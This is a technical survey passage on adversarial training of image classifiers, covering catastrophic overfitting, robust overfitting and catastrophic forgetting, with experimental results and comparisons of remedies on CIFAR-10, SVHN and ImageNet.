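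Kim and colleagues' remedy is a better test of the idea. They computed the FGSM direction as usual, then evaluated the network at several evenly spaced points along it. They trained on the smallest perturbation that caused an error, or on the full one if none did. The extra evaluations need no further gradients, so they add little computation. In their 200-epoch experiment, the method prevented the collapse, and accuracy under PGD on the training images approached 100%.

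Two other experiments make it unlikely that a fixed perturbation size is the root cause. PGD training that pushed every pixel to the edge of the budget did not collapse, so full-size perturbations alone are not enough to cause a collapse. They are not necessary either, because the one-step DeepFool training that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli studied did collapse, although the size of its perturbations varies from image to image. Full-size perturbations risk causing a collapse when a single gradient determines their direction.

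The remedy also weakens the training examples. De Jorge and colleagues found that it failed to prevent collapse in some settings. Pan lists its accuracy as 38.33% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights.

### Features that trigger the collapse

Most studies observe a collapse and then try to prevent it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues instead made networks collapse under conditions where they normally would not. To every image x with label y they added a pattern that depends only on the label:

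$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

Each pattern v(y) consists of broad areas of +1 and −1, and β is its strength. With β = 8/255, for instance, the pattern raises or lowers each pixel value by 8. A network can recognise the class from the pattern alone.

On ordinary CIFAR-10, FGSM training in this set-up did not collapse with a budget of 4/255 or 6/255. With the added patterns, the outcome depended on β relative to the budget ε. If β was much smaller, an attacker could wipe out the pattern, so the network did not use it and was about as robust as before. If β was much larger, the pattern survived every permitted attack, and the network could use it to become very robust. When β was close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero. In this range, a little of the pattern may survive an attack, but too little to identify the class reliably, so a robust network also has to use the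 picture.

To see which information the networks used, the researchers tested them on images without patterns and on images with the pattern of a wrong class. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, the PGD-trained network used both the picture and the pattern, while a network with ordinary training used only the pattern. The FGSM-trained network used both at first, but after it collapsed at around epoch 8, it used only the pattern and its accuracy on images without patterns fell. The researchers describe this as forgetting the original data, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a similar loss of features that several classes share.

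The curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes around an image, suggests how the switch happened. It rose steeply in the first epochs under both FGSM and PGD training, then levelled off under PGD but kept rising under FGSM, where it ended about 100 times as high. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues infer that a network becomes more non-linear to combine easy features with harder ones. PGD still finds damaging perturbations when the loss curves, so the network has to remain robust. FGSM approximates the loss as linear, so it fails beyond a certain curvature. In their explanation, the network can then drop the harder features and rely on the easy ones, which they call a shortcut.

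To test whether the combination of features caused the collapse, the researchers removed from each picture everything that overlapped mathematically with the patterns, then added the patterns as before. None of the combinations of β and ε they had used earlier led to a collapse, and curvature stayed low. However, the removal also makes the task easier, because nothing in the picture can obscure the pattern. The control therefore does not fully separate the need to combine features from the difficulty of the task.

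This is the strongest causal evidence on catastrophic overfitting, because the researchers changed one aspect of the data and the collapse appeared. They got the same result on CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and two collections of larger images. But they chose the added features themselves, and nobody has identified which features of natural photographs have the same effect.

In one experiment, researchers used a low-pass filter to remove the fine detail from CIFAR-10 images, leaving only gradual changes in brightness. FGSM training at 8/255 then reached 47.0% accuracy under PGD instead of zero, and standard accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%. At 16/255, accuracy under PGD still ended at zero with the filter. Fine detail is therefore part of the cause at 8/255, but other features must contribute at 16/255.

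### Perturbations that lower the loss

The loss in the constructed example is equal at both ends of the line. If the hump were slightly lopsided, the loss at s = 1 could fall below the loss at s = 0, making the FGSM image one of the "abnormal adversarial examples" mentioned earlier as a possible warning sign. Lin, Yu and Liu (2023) proposed in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* that such examples also drive the collapse.

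Lin and colleagues' main experiment used FGSM with a random start and a budget of 16/255. Even before the collapse, the loss was less linear around the few abnormal examples than around other images. The number of abnormal examples rose to 19 times its earlier level when the collapse began in epoch 9, and to 66 times that level an epoch later. Within epoch 9, accuracy under PGD fell almost to zero in 18 batches while the count of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70. Lin and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which training on abnormal examples distorts the network further, which produces more of them.

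The researchers tested this by leaving the abnormal examples out of training, which delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. So the abnormal examples speed up the process, as the vicious-circle explanation predicts, but something else starts it. The researchers concluded the same and attributed the examples to a distortion that was already present.

Their second intervention was a penalty with two parts. One grows with the number of abnormal examples, and the other with how much FGSM perturbations change the network's outputs. Training with this penalty did not collapse in their experiments. But because the second part directly penalizes large output changes within the perturbation budget, the penalty may work by keeping the network smooth, much as GradAlign does. Its success therefore does not show that abnormal examples come first.

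### The comparison with backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule an attacker plants in a network by tampering with its training data. The network behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small sticker on a photograph, and then returns the class the attacker chose. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a collapsed network has learned something similar. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation may carry information about that label. A network that learned to use this information could classify FGSM images without becoming robust.

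If this is right, the perturbations for images of the same class should share a pattern. Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the FGSM perturbations for each class and added a term to the training loss that penalised perturbations close to that average. At a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM training with a random start normally ended with zero accuracy under 50-step PGD, but with the added term it ended with 21.00%. Results were similar with another network design and on CIFAR-100.

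Other results in the same paper fit the idea less well. The perturbations for different classes were clearly distinct before the collapse but overlapped almost completely afterward. That overlap is hard to reconcile with a strong trigger for each class. The researchers respond that the trigger makes up only a small part of each perturbation, and they call the collapse a weak-trigger case. The accuracy figures also point to a weak effect. On training images, a collapsed network classified FGSM examples at least as well as ordinary ones. In the final evaluation on CIFAR-10, however, FGSM perturbations lowered its accuracy to 76.62%, compared with 80.80% on ordinary images and 83.16% on images with random noise alone.

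Zhao and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the network on clean data, a standard treatment for backdoors. When a network collapsed, they trained it on unaltered images for one epoch and then resumed FGSM training. They tested five versions, which differed in the layers they trained or reset. They describe the benefit as short-lived and warn that the collapse tends to return, but the results in their tables are more favourable. With FGSM and a random start, four of the five versions were stable in all three runs, and fine-tuning the whole network gave a final accuracy of 21.75% under 50-step PGD. The description and the tables would agree if they repeated the clean epoch after each collapse.

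Either way, the result is weak evidence for a backdoor in particular. An epoch on clean images changes the weights in many ways, and any of these could make the FGSM gradient informative again. The result does show that a network can leave the collapsed state without training on PGD examples. Li, Jana and colleagues had earlier used a few batches of PGD training to do this.

The paper's other remedy penalizes unusually large weights. Collapsed networks contained a few weights far larger than the average in their layer, like the oversized edge detector in the four-filter network. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that grows exponentially once a weight exceeds roughly ten times the layer's average size. In three runs at 16/255, FGSM training with a random start no longer collapsed and finished at 22.70% accuracy under 50-step PGD. A general penalty on all weights did not prevent the collapse.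 Cutting oversized weights back to a fixed limit helped at first, but training remained unstable.

The researchers then applied this penalty to "unlearnable" data, where every image contains a faint label-dependent pattern, added so that networks learn the patterns and fail on ordinary images. The setup resembles the feature-injection experiment, but the network trains without any attack. With patterns of strength 4/255, the penalty raised accuracy on clean images from 17.50% to 86.71%. With patterns of strength 8/255, accuracy with the penalty reached only 46.57%. The penalty's similar effect here and on catastrophic overfitting supports a link between catastrophic overfitting and reliance on easy, label-dependent patterns, at least when the patterns are weak.

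### Why training does not reverse the collapse

Once a network has collapsed and lost nearly all its robustness, continuing FGSM training to the end usually doesn't restore it. Pan looked for the reason in the path the weights take. The experiment used plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. It also kept a moving average of the weights, which shifted 0.05% of the way towards the current weights after each batch. The average therefore mostly reflects the last 2,000 batches, or about five epochs.

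Over the 100 batches in which the collapse occurred, the current network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while a network using the averaged weights stayed at 44% to 46%. Pan then measured the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the collapse, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness along this path, while the training loss varied by no more than 7.5% in either direction. Because the training loss is almost flat along the path, it does little to move the weights back towards the robust network.

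In Pan's run, standard accuracy rose from 73% to 80% in the same 100 batches in which robustness fell, whereas in the run that Li, Wu and colleagues followed, it dipped at the collapse. The two studies differ in the attack and in how often they measured, and Li, Wu and colleagues used training images. A temporary dip in standard accuracy therefore does not seem essential to the collapse.

The flat path is a better explanation for why a collapse lasts than for why it begins. Pan suggests that random variation between batches can move the weights in directions that the loss does not control. In plain FGSM training, however, the weights drifted in the same direction for so long that the average eventually moved with them. Random variation alone should not do that, so something must be pushing the weights. One candidate is the shortcut that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe, because easy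 features raise accuracy once FGSM has stopped enforcing robustness. Spontaneous recoveries are also hard to explain if nothing pulls the weights back, though Kim and colleagues and Li, Jana and colleagues observed them in training with a random start.

Pan used the observation to design a remedy that resets the weights to their average when robust accuracy on validation images drops by more than eight percentage points. The remedy failed with plain FGSM training because the averaged weights were no longer robust. It worked with a more elaborate single-step method, which collapsed in two of four runs without the resets and in none of four with them.

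Three of those four runs never triggered a reset, so the evidence that a reset can rescue a run comes mostly from the fourth, which finished at 50.61% under AutoAttack. When the threshold was ten points instead of eight, the reset came one epoch later, after the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%. A reset at a fixed epoch, without monitoring, gave 49.99%, so returning to the robust weights in time was enough to save the run.

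### What the remedies reveal about the cause

Several of these explanations come with a penalty that prevented the collapse in the original experiments. The penalties act on gradients, outputs, weights and perturbations, so they cannot all be removing the initial cause. A collapse seems to need several conditions at once, and removing any one of them may be enough to prevent it. A penalty may also prevent the collapse through a side effect, such as making the network smoother in general.

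Testing remedies under the same conditions helps show which are dependable. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) used more than twenty methods to train the same network design for 100 epochs, three times each. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the standard deviation across runs after the ± sign.

| Method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time in seconds |
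|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 |
| N-FGSM with the penalty of Lin and colleagues | 77.67% | 47.38 ± 0.18% | 1,864 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 |

Plain FGSM does not score zero here because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD on validation images. A run that collapses at epoch 20 is still scored on its robustness at epoch 19. The table therefore understates how often methods collapse and is better evidence of how much robustness they can reach. Noise reaches as much robustness as GradAlign in about a third of the time.

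The ELLE result is odd. ELLE's penalty takes less compute than GradAlign's but also encourages the loss to be locally linear, so on the linearity account it should be about as safe. The average and spread are consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under 50-step PGD the average was 47.19% with a spread of only 8.82 points, so the failed run probably still looked fairly robust to PGD. That failure would be harder to detect than the usual collapse, which PGD exposes at once. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues saw something similar after injecting features into larger images. PGD found few damaging perturbations in a collapsed network, but AutoAttack found many.

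GradAlign can also fail. Zhao and colleagues found that it collapsed in all three runs at 16/255, ending with zero accuracy under PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had reported no collapse at the same budget, and the choice of λ or the training schedule could explain the difference. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that both GradAlign and N-FGSM sometimes needed stronger settings to prevent collapse on data with injected patterns. A failed run is evidence against the linearity account only if the loss stayed nearly linear while robustness disappeared; otherwise, the penalty was too weak.

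Newer remedies have not settled why robustness collapses suddenly. *SORA* (2026), a paper on attacks that also use curvature, groups earlier methods by strategy, and one group adjusts the step size during training. A 2025 method in this group chooses the step for each image by comparing the direction of the random noise with that of the gradient. Adjusting the step is consistent with the finding that larger steps bring on the collapse, but these methods do not explain why a step that was safe for many epochs becomes unsafe later.

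The growth of the pixel gradient is best regarded as a correlate, because Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that most of it came after the loss of robustness. Distortion and the surge in abnormal examples also accompany the collapse, and removing the abnormal examples only postponed it. The evidence that non-linearity causes FGSM to fail is stronger, because misalignment appears before the collapse and keeping the loss smooth usually prevents it. Larger steps, larger budgets and label-dependent features of the right strength are among the few changes that have made otherwise stable training collapse.

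None of these accounts easily explains the results on ImageNet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found no collapse there with plain FGSM at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM training did not. On CIFAR-10 a random start usually delays the collapse, and neither shorter perturbations nor greater variety would explain the opposite result on ImageNet. The researchers did not have the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so the reversal may be due to chance.

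## How does robust overfitting differ from catastrophic overfitting?

In robust overfitting, robust accuracy gradually falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images. It mainly affects long runs of multi-step training. Rice, Wong and Kolter named the problem in 2020, the same year they named catastrophic overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, they repeated the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ran it for 200 epochs.

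### The decline after the first learning-rate drop

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Rice and colleagues started at 0.1 and divided the rate by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Shortly after the first drop, the network reached its best result, classifying 56.8% of test images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack. Its robustness then declined for the rest of training, ending at 48.6%.

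The attack became less effective on the training images over the same period. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) tracked a smaller network trained on the same schedule. The network's robust accuracy on training images rose from about 60% near epoch 100 to 84% at epoch 200, when its robust accuracy on test images was only 43%. Ordinary training rarely produces such a decline in test results. They usually keep improving, so practitioners commonly train for as long as possible.

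Robust overfitting does not require a sudden drop in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues tried several smoother schedules, and each gave a smoother robust accuracy curve with a lower peak and a similar decline. On SVHN, where they started at a learning rate of 0.01, robustness began to fall before the rate was dropped. Larger networks also overfit. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network raised its best robust accuracy to 58.2% and its final robust accuracy to 51.2%, which is still a seven-point decline.

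### Standard accuracy in the same runs

Rice and colleagues reported both accuracies at the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on test images, and also averaged over the last five epochs. The accuracies in the table are calculated from their error rates. TRADES is a multi-step method that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss based on how far an attack shifts the network's outputs. A "length budget" limits the straight-line length of the whole perturbation instead of the change in each pixel value.

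| Training run | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end | Standard accuracy, best checkpoint | Standard accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM with random start | 46.3% | 40.2% | 86.4% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
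| CIFAR-100, PGD, length budget | 43.2% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet, PGD, length budget | 37.0% | 5.2% | 59.9% | 36.8% |

Robust accuracy fell in all twelve runs that Rice and colleagues reported, including four not shown in the table. Standard accuracy rose in eight of the twelve, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. On datasets of small images, then, prolonged multi-step training usually reduces robustness and leaves standard accuracy about the same or slightly higher.

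One exception is ImageNet, where both accuracies fell a long way, but these runs continued the training of networks that other researchers had already made robust, and the results were noisy. In the run with the per-pixel budget, standard accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points over the last five epochs. Another exception is a TRADES run on CIFAR-10 with a length budget, which lost 18 points of standard accuracy. Poor settings may explain this loss, because Rice and colleagues could not find recommended settings for that case and used their own, and the network's best robust accuracy was 46.4%, against 71.6% for PGD training with the same budget. They also wrote that both accuracies decline on CIFAR-100, although their figures show this only with the length budget.

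Other experiments mostly show the same pattern. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 52.64% to 44.92%, while its standard accuracy rose from 83.75% to 84.82%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack also fell, from 47.74% to 41.84%, so the loss of robustness does not depend on testing with PGD. Their TRADES run on CIFAR-100 was an exception, losing 1.7 points of standard accuracy.

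*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* lists a "best" standard accuracy of 85.57% and a last one of 84.56% for PGD training on CIFAR-10, which appears to contradict this pattern. The "best" figure is probably the highest standard accuracy at any point in the run, since similar networks reach only about 82% to 84% at their most robust checkpoint. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites recent theoretical work on the combination of good standard accuracy and declining robustness.

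### Early stopping and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep a checkpoint from before robust accuracy declines. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and chose the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on them. Its robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set, so choosing by test accuracy had inflated the result only slightly.

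Early stopping also changed how newer methods compared with PGD training. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues found that this result came from a checkpoint shortly after the learning rate dropped. With the same network design and attack, PGD training reached 57.7% when stopped at its best checkpoint.

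They then tried the usual remedies for ordinary overfitting. The results below are for a smaller network than the one in the previous table. A similar network from Dong and colleagues finished at 44.92% without any of these remedies.

| Remedy | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end | Standard accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 53.3% | 53.1% | 81.8% |
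| Penalty on the absolute size of weights (ℓ1) | 51.4% | 47.0% | 84.1% |
| Penalty on the squared size of weights (ℓ2) | 53.6% | 44.8% | 84.3% |
| Cutout (masking a patch of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% | 83.2% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and labels) | 53.7% | 50.9% | 76.7% |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 59.8% | 52.9% | 77.0% |

None of the alternatives beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Stronger weight penalties stopped the decline but also kept the network from fitting its training data well. The paper gives two final robust accuracies for the ℓ2 penalty, 44.8% and 48.6%, both well below the early stopping result. With the extra images, robust accuracy swung by almost ten points from one epoch to another instead of declining steadily, and stopping at a good epoch gave the best result in the table.

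### Comparison with catastrophic overfitting

Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting both reduce accuracy on test images attacked with PGD, so one test score is not always enough to tell them apart. The comparison below combines these findings with the earlier ones on catastrophic overfitting.

| | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Training attack | Usually a single step | Usually several steps, but also a single step that still works |
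| Speed | Often about one epoch | Many epochs |
| Fall in robust accuracy on test images | Usually to zero | About 1 to 8 points on small images, 23 to 32 on ImageNet |
| Robust accuracy on training images | Falls, usually to zero, under a stronger attack | Keeps rising |
| Accuracy under the training attack | Rises on training and test images | Rises on training images, falls on test images |
| Reversibility | Sometimes reverses by itself, and a few batches of PGD training can restore robustness | The usual remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint |

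Robust accuracy on the training images separates the two more reliably than the speed or size of the drop. The DeepFool collapse took almost thirty epochs, and one of the ImageNet networks finished with only 5.2% robust accuracy, nearly as low as a collapsed network. A collapsed network fails under PGD even on its training images, whereas a network with robust overfitting fails only on images it has not trained on. Wong and colleagues' PGD check on a training batch would therefore miss robust overfitting.

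There is less evidence on whether robust overfitting is reversible. In one 200-epoch run, Rice and colleagues raised the learning rate and then lowered it, and in each phase robustness improved and then deteriorated. Changing the learning rate may therefore recover some of the lost robustness, but they did not test this directly.

The clearest evidence that the two are separate comes from runs with the same training method. Rice and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a random start. With a step size of 10/255, training eventually ended in catastrophic overfitting. Reducing the step size to 7/255 prevented this, but accuracy under PGD still fell from 46.3% to 40.2% over 200 epochs. A 50-epoch run with a different schedule finished at 46.8%, close to the best checkpoint of the long run. So the step size determined whether the network collapsed, while the length and schedule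 of training determined whether it showed the slower decline of robust overfitting.

"Loss of robust accuracy during prolonged training" describes robust overfitting better than catastrophic overfitting. A longer run gives catastrophic overfitting more chances to happen, but it sometimes happens within ten epochs, and multi-step training can usually continue for 200 epochs without it. Robust overfitting sets in when training continues past the point where further fitting helps on new images. "Prolonged" can still mean a short run, since on SVHN that point came after only about ten epochs.

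Later papers generally distinguish between the two terms. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* treats them as separate problems, with robust overfitting being typical of multi-step training and catastrophic overfitting being typical of single-step training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* makes the same distinction but proposes a common framework for both.

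### Memorising labels that are too confident

The standard "one-hot" training label assigns probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to every other class. This label may be too confident for an adversarial example. If a photograph of a cat already looks somewhat like a dog, a permitted perturbation can make it more ambiguous, yet the loss reaches zero only when the network assigns probability 1 to "cat". Dong and colleagues argue that such labels are effectively noisy, and that robustness on new images declines when the network starts to memorise them.

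They first showed that networks can memorize attacked training images. They gave every training image a random label and trained with TRADES, and the network still reached almost 100% accuracy on the attacked images. PGD training failed to fit random labels, which they traced to unstable gradients. Since PGD training fits true labels easily and does suffer robust overfitting, the random-label experiment provides little evidence about what happens in a normal run.

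Two observations are more directly relevant to the explanation. First, Dong and colleagues found no robust overfitting at small budgets, where a confident label is more reasonable. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports a weaker version of this trend, with a smaller decline at 2/255 than at larger budgets. Second, Dong and colleagues trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked the training images by their loss under attack. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.85 (Kendall's coefficient, where 1 means identical order). Difficulty therefore seems to depend on the image rather than the particular network, though a difficult image does not necessarily have an unsuitable label.

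Their intervention discourages overconfident answers. For each training image, the procedure keeps a running average of the network's predictions, made up of 90% of the old average and 10% of the new prediction. It then adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L(\theta,\, x_{\text{adv}},\, y) + w\,\left\| f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}) - \hat{p} \right\|_2^2$$

Here f is the network's list of class probabilities, p̂ is the running average scaled to sum to 1, and w sets the strength of the penalty. If the network's predictions for an image have been uncertain for many epochs, the penalty discourages a sudden change to a confident prediction. On CIFAR-10, the network's robust accuracy peaked at 55.79% and finished at 54.83%, a loss of about one percentage point instead of nearly eight.

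This is good evidence that the remedy works, but weaker evidence about the cause. The running average comes from predictions on unaltered images, so the penalty also keeps the network's answers on ordinary and attacked images close together, which could improve robustness by itself. Softening all the labels by the same amount reduced the loss only from 7.7 to 4.8 points. Having two networks select training images for each other, leaving out those with suspect labels, reduced it to 0.8 points. This suggests that particular images matter more than the general form of the labels.

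### Atypical training images

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, looked at which images these might be. They used an existing measure of how far a network must memorise an image to classify it:

$$\text{mem}(x) = P(\text{correct on } x \mid x \text{ in training set}) - P(\text{correct on } x \mid x \text{ left out})$$

An image scores close to 1 if networks classify it correctly only when they have trained on it. About 40% of CIFAR-100 training images score above 0.15, and Xu and colleagues called these atypical. One example is a plate that looks like an apple. A network that learns to classify it as a plate may mistake apples for plates.

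The researchers removed all the atypical images and repeated PGD training. Removing so much data would normally lower accuracy, but at the end of training, standard accuracy on typical test images was 92%, compared with 85% after training on the full set, and robust accuracy was 52%, compared with 44%. Both accuracies still declined slightly late in training, so atypical images cannot be the only cause of the decline.

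The explanation also accounts for why robust accuracy falls while standard accuracy rises. Xu and colleagues compared the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy, reached soon after the first learning-rate drop, to the checkpoint with the highest standard accuracy, reached near the end of training.

| CIFAR-100 test images | Standard accuracy, most robust checkpoint | Standard accuracy, late checkpoint | Robust accuracy, most robust checkpoint | Robust accuracy, late checkpoint |
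|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56.9% | 57.8% | 27.4% | 21.9% |
| Typical | 90.6% | 88.3% | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| Atypical | 29.5% | 40.1% | 7.7% | 8.3% |

Late in training, the network learned to recognise more atypical images, but these images became hardly more resistant to attack. Typical images, which accounted for most of the network's robustness, became easier to attack. As a result, overall standard accuracy rose while overall robust accuracy fell.

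*Advancing Example Exploitation* supports this with a different intervention. It used TRADES, whose loss has separate terms for standard accuracy and robustness, and changed the weight of each term for selected CIFAR-10 images. Increasing the weight of the accuracy term for the hardest 30% of training images raised standard accuracy but made robust overfitting severe. Reducing that weight eased the decline in robustness but caused a large drop in standard accuracy. Increasing the weight of the robustness term for the easiest images also eased the decline. The label and atypical-image explanations overlap, since a fully confident label is unsuitable for an atypical image such as a plate that resembles an apple.

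### Sharp loss surfaces

A third explanation concerns the sharpness of the loss surface, meaning how much small changes to the weights increase the loss. Researchers have long associated flat surfaces with good results on new data in ordinary training. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* measured sharpness by moving a network's weights in a random direction and recomputing the PGD attack at each point. In PGD training on CIFAR-10, the surface stayed flat until robustness peaked at epoch 103 and became sharper as the gap between training and test robustness grew.

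Timing alone does not establish a cause, and the paper describes the surface as sharpening just after the gap widens. Sharpness could therefore be a result of the network fitting its training images too closely. The researchers tested its role by training the network to withstand the worst small change to its own weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{v \in V}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta + v,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

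In each layer, the change v can be at most a small fraction of the size of the weights, 1% in the main comparison. Each update attacks the images, moves the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole batch, computes the training gradient at the shifted weights, and then removes v. This adds about 8% to the training time.

| Dataset | PGD training, best | PGD training, last | With weight perturbation, best | With weight perturbation, last |
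|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.36% | 44.49% | 59.12% | 55.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79% | 44.44% | 55.39% | 54.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22% | 20.82% | 30.71% | 30.28% |

These are robust accuracies on test images. The decline almost disappeared on the two CIFAR datasets and shrank from about nine points to three on SVHN. Random weight changes of a similar size left test robustness almost the same, so the direction of the change mattered. Early stopping produced the flattest surface of the methods compared, partly because the network had not yet fitted its training images well, but it did not produce the most robust network. Very strong weight perturbation lowered robustness on both training and test images.

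All three explanations have some support from interventions, but each intervention changes more than the supposed cause. The running-average penalty and the weight perturbation gave almost the same final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 54.83% and 54.73%, and lowered final standard accuracy by about 2 and 3.5 points respectively. Both methods may limit how closely the network fits difficult images, which would explain the similar results, but neither paper tested this.

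*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for treating robust overfitting with special-purpose fixes instead of tracing it to a fundamental limitation of adversarial training. It changes the objective so that the attack maximises how far a wrong class outscores the correct one, instead of maximising the training loss. It describes this change as eliminating robust overfitting in one place and mitigating it in another. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

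## What have researchers meant by catastrophic forgetting in adversarial training?

Researchers have used "catastrophic forgetting" to mean at least five different things in adversarial training. The term originally referred to two tasks learned in succession, so researchers who apply it to adversarial training have to decide what counts as the earlier task.

| What the network loses | Training that may cause the loss | Accuracy that measures it |
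|---|---|---|
| Robustness to weaker attacks | Training on stronger attacks | Robust |
| Robustness to an earlier type of attack | Training on another type of attack, or on ordinary images | Robust |
| Correct answers on earlier adversarial examples | Later epochs of the same run | Robust, on stored examples |
| What it learned from earlier minibatches | Repeated training on other minibatches | Standard |
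| Accuracy on ordinary inputs, or knowledge from pretraining | Training an already trained model on adversarial examples | Usually standard |

Most of the detailed measurements concern robustness rather than standard accuracy.

### Robustness to weaker attacks

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, used the term catastrophic forgetting two years before Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. They thought PGD training generalised poorly because it uses a strong attack from the start, so they divided training into lessons of rising difficulty. The network trained on unaltered images in lesson 0, one-step PGD examples in lesson 1, two-step examples in lesson 2, and so on, up to seven steps on CIFAR-10 and ten on SVHN. The budget stayed fixed across lessons, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 12/255 for SVHN.

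After each epoch, the researchers measured the share of validation images that the network classified correctly under every attack up to the current lesson. When this share had not risen for ten epochs, they restored the best weights and began the next lesson.

One would expect a network that trains on nine-step PGD to cope with six-step PGD as well. On SVHN it did not. Accuracy under six-step and seven-step PGD reached almost 100% after lesson 7, but during lesson 9 accuracy under six-step PGD dropped below 10%. Cai and colleagues called this catastrophic forgetting. Their remedy, batch mixing, keeps the earlier attacks in every batch. In lesson l, the training loss for an image becomes

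$$\frac{1}{l+1}\sum_{i=0}^{l} L(\theta,\, A_i(x),\, y)$$

where A₀(x) is the unaltered image and Aᵢ(x) is the image after i-step PGD. In practice, each attack supplies an equal share of the batch.

The researchers ran two tests on the trained network. One used only the attacks from the lessons, and the other added PGD with up to 100 steps, the C&W attack and attacks computed on other networks. In both tests, an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack.

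| Dataset and network | Attacks from the lessons, no mixing | Attacks from the lessons, with mixing | Wider set of attacks, no mixing | Wider set of attacks, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 67.48% | 73.36% | 41.09% | 2.85% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 63.85% | 73.05% | 41.40% | 1.20% |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 10.72% | 79.02% | 0.00% | 0.43% |
| SVHN, DenseNet-161 | 8.25% | 65.16% | 0.01% | 0.25% |

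Batch mixing clearly reduces the forgetting it was designed to prevent, with gains of 57 to 68 percentage points on SVHN. But stronger attacks still succeeded against the networks, and on CIFAR-10 mixing removed nearly all the robustness that the lessons alone had produced. Cai and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the attacks used in training.

That result also makes it doubtful that the SVHN network was generally robust by lesson 7. Its accuracy under seven-step PGD was almost 100%, but conventional PGD training in the same study reached at most 40.38% on SVHN under the wider set of attacks. The network probably lost a defence that worked only against PGD with particular numbers of steps. If so, this case is closer to catastrophic overfitting than the term "catastrophic forgetting" suggests.

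The study also contains a possible case of catastrophic overfitting in multi-step training. A DenseNet-161 trained conventionally with ten-step PGD on SVHN reached 88% accuracy under that attack, but only 9% under 50 steps and 5% under 100. At an earlier checkpoint, its accuracy had been between 40% and 50% under every PGD attack with at least three steps. If the change was sudden, it fits the general definition that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli later gave, but Cai and colleagues did not report how quickly it happened.

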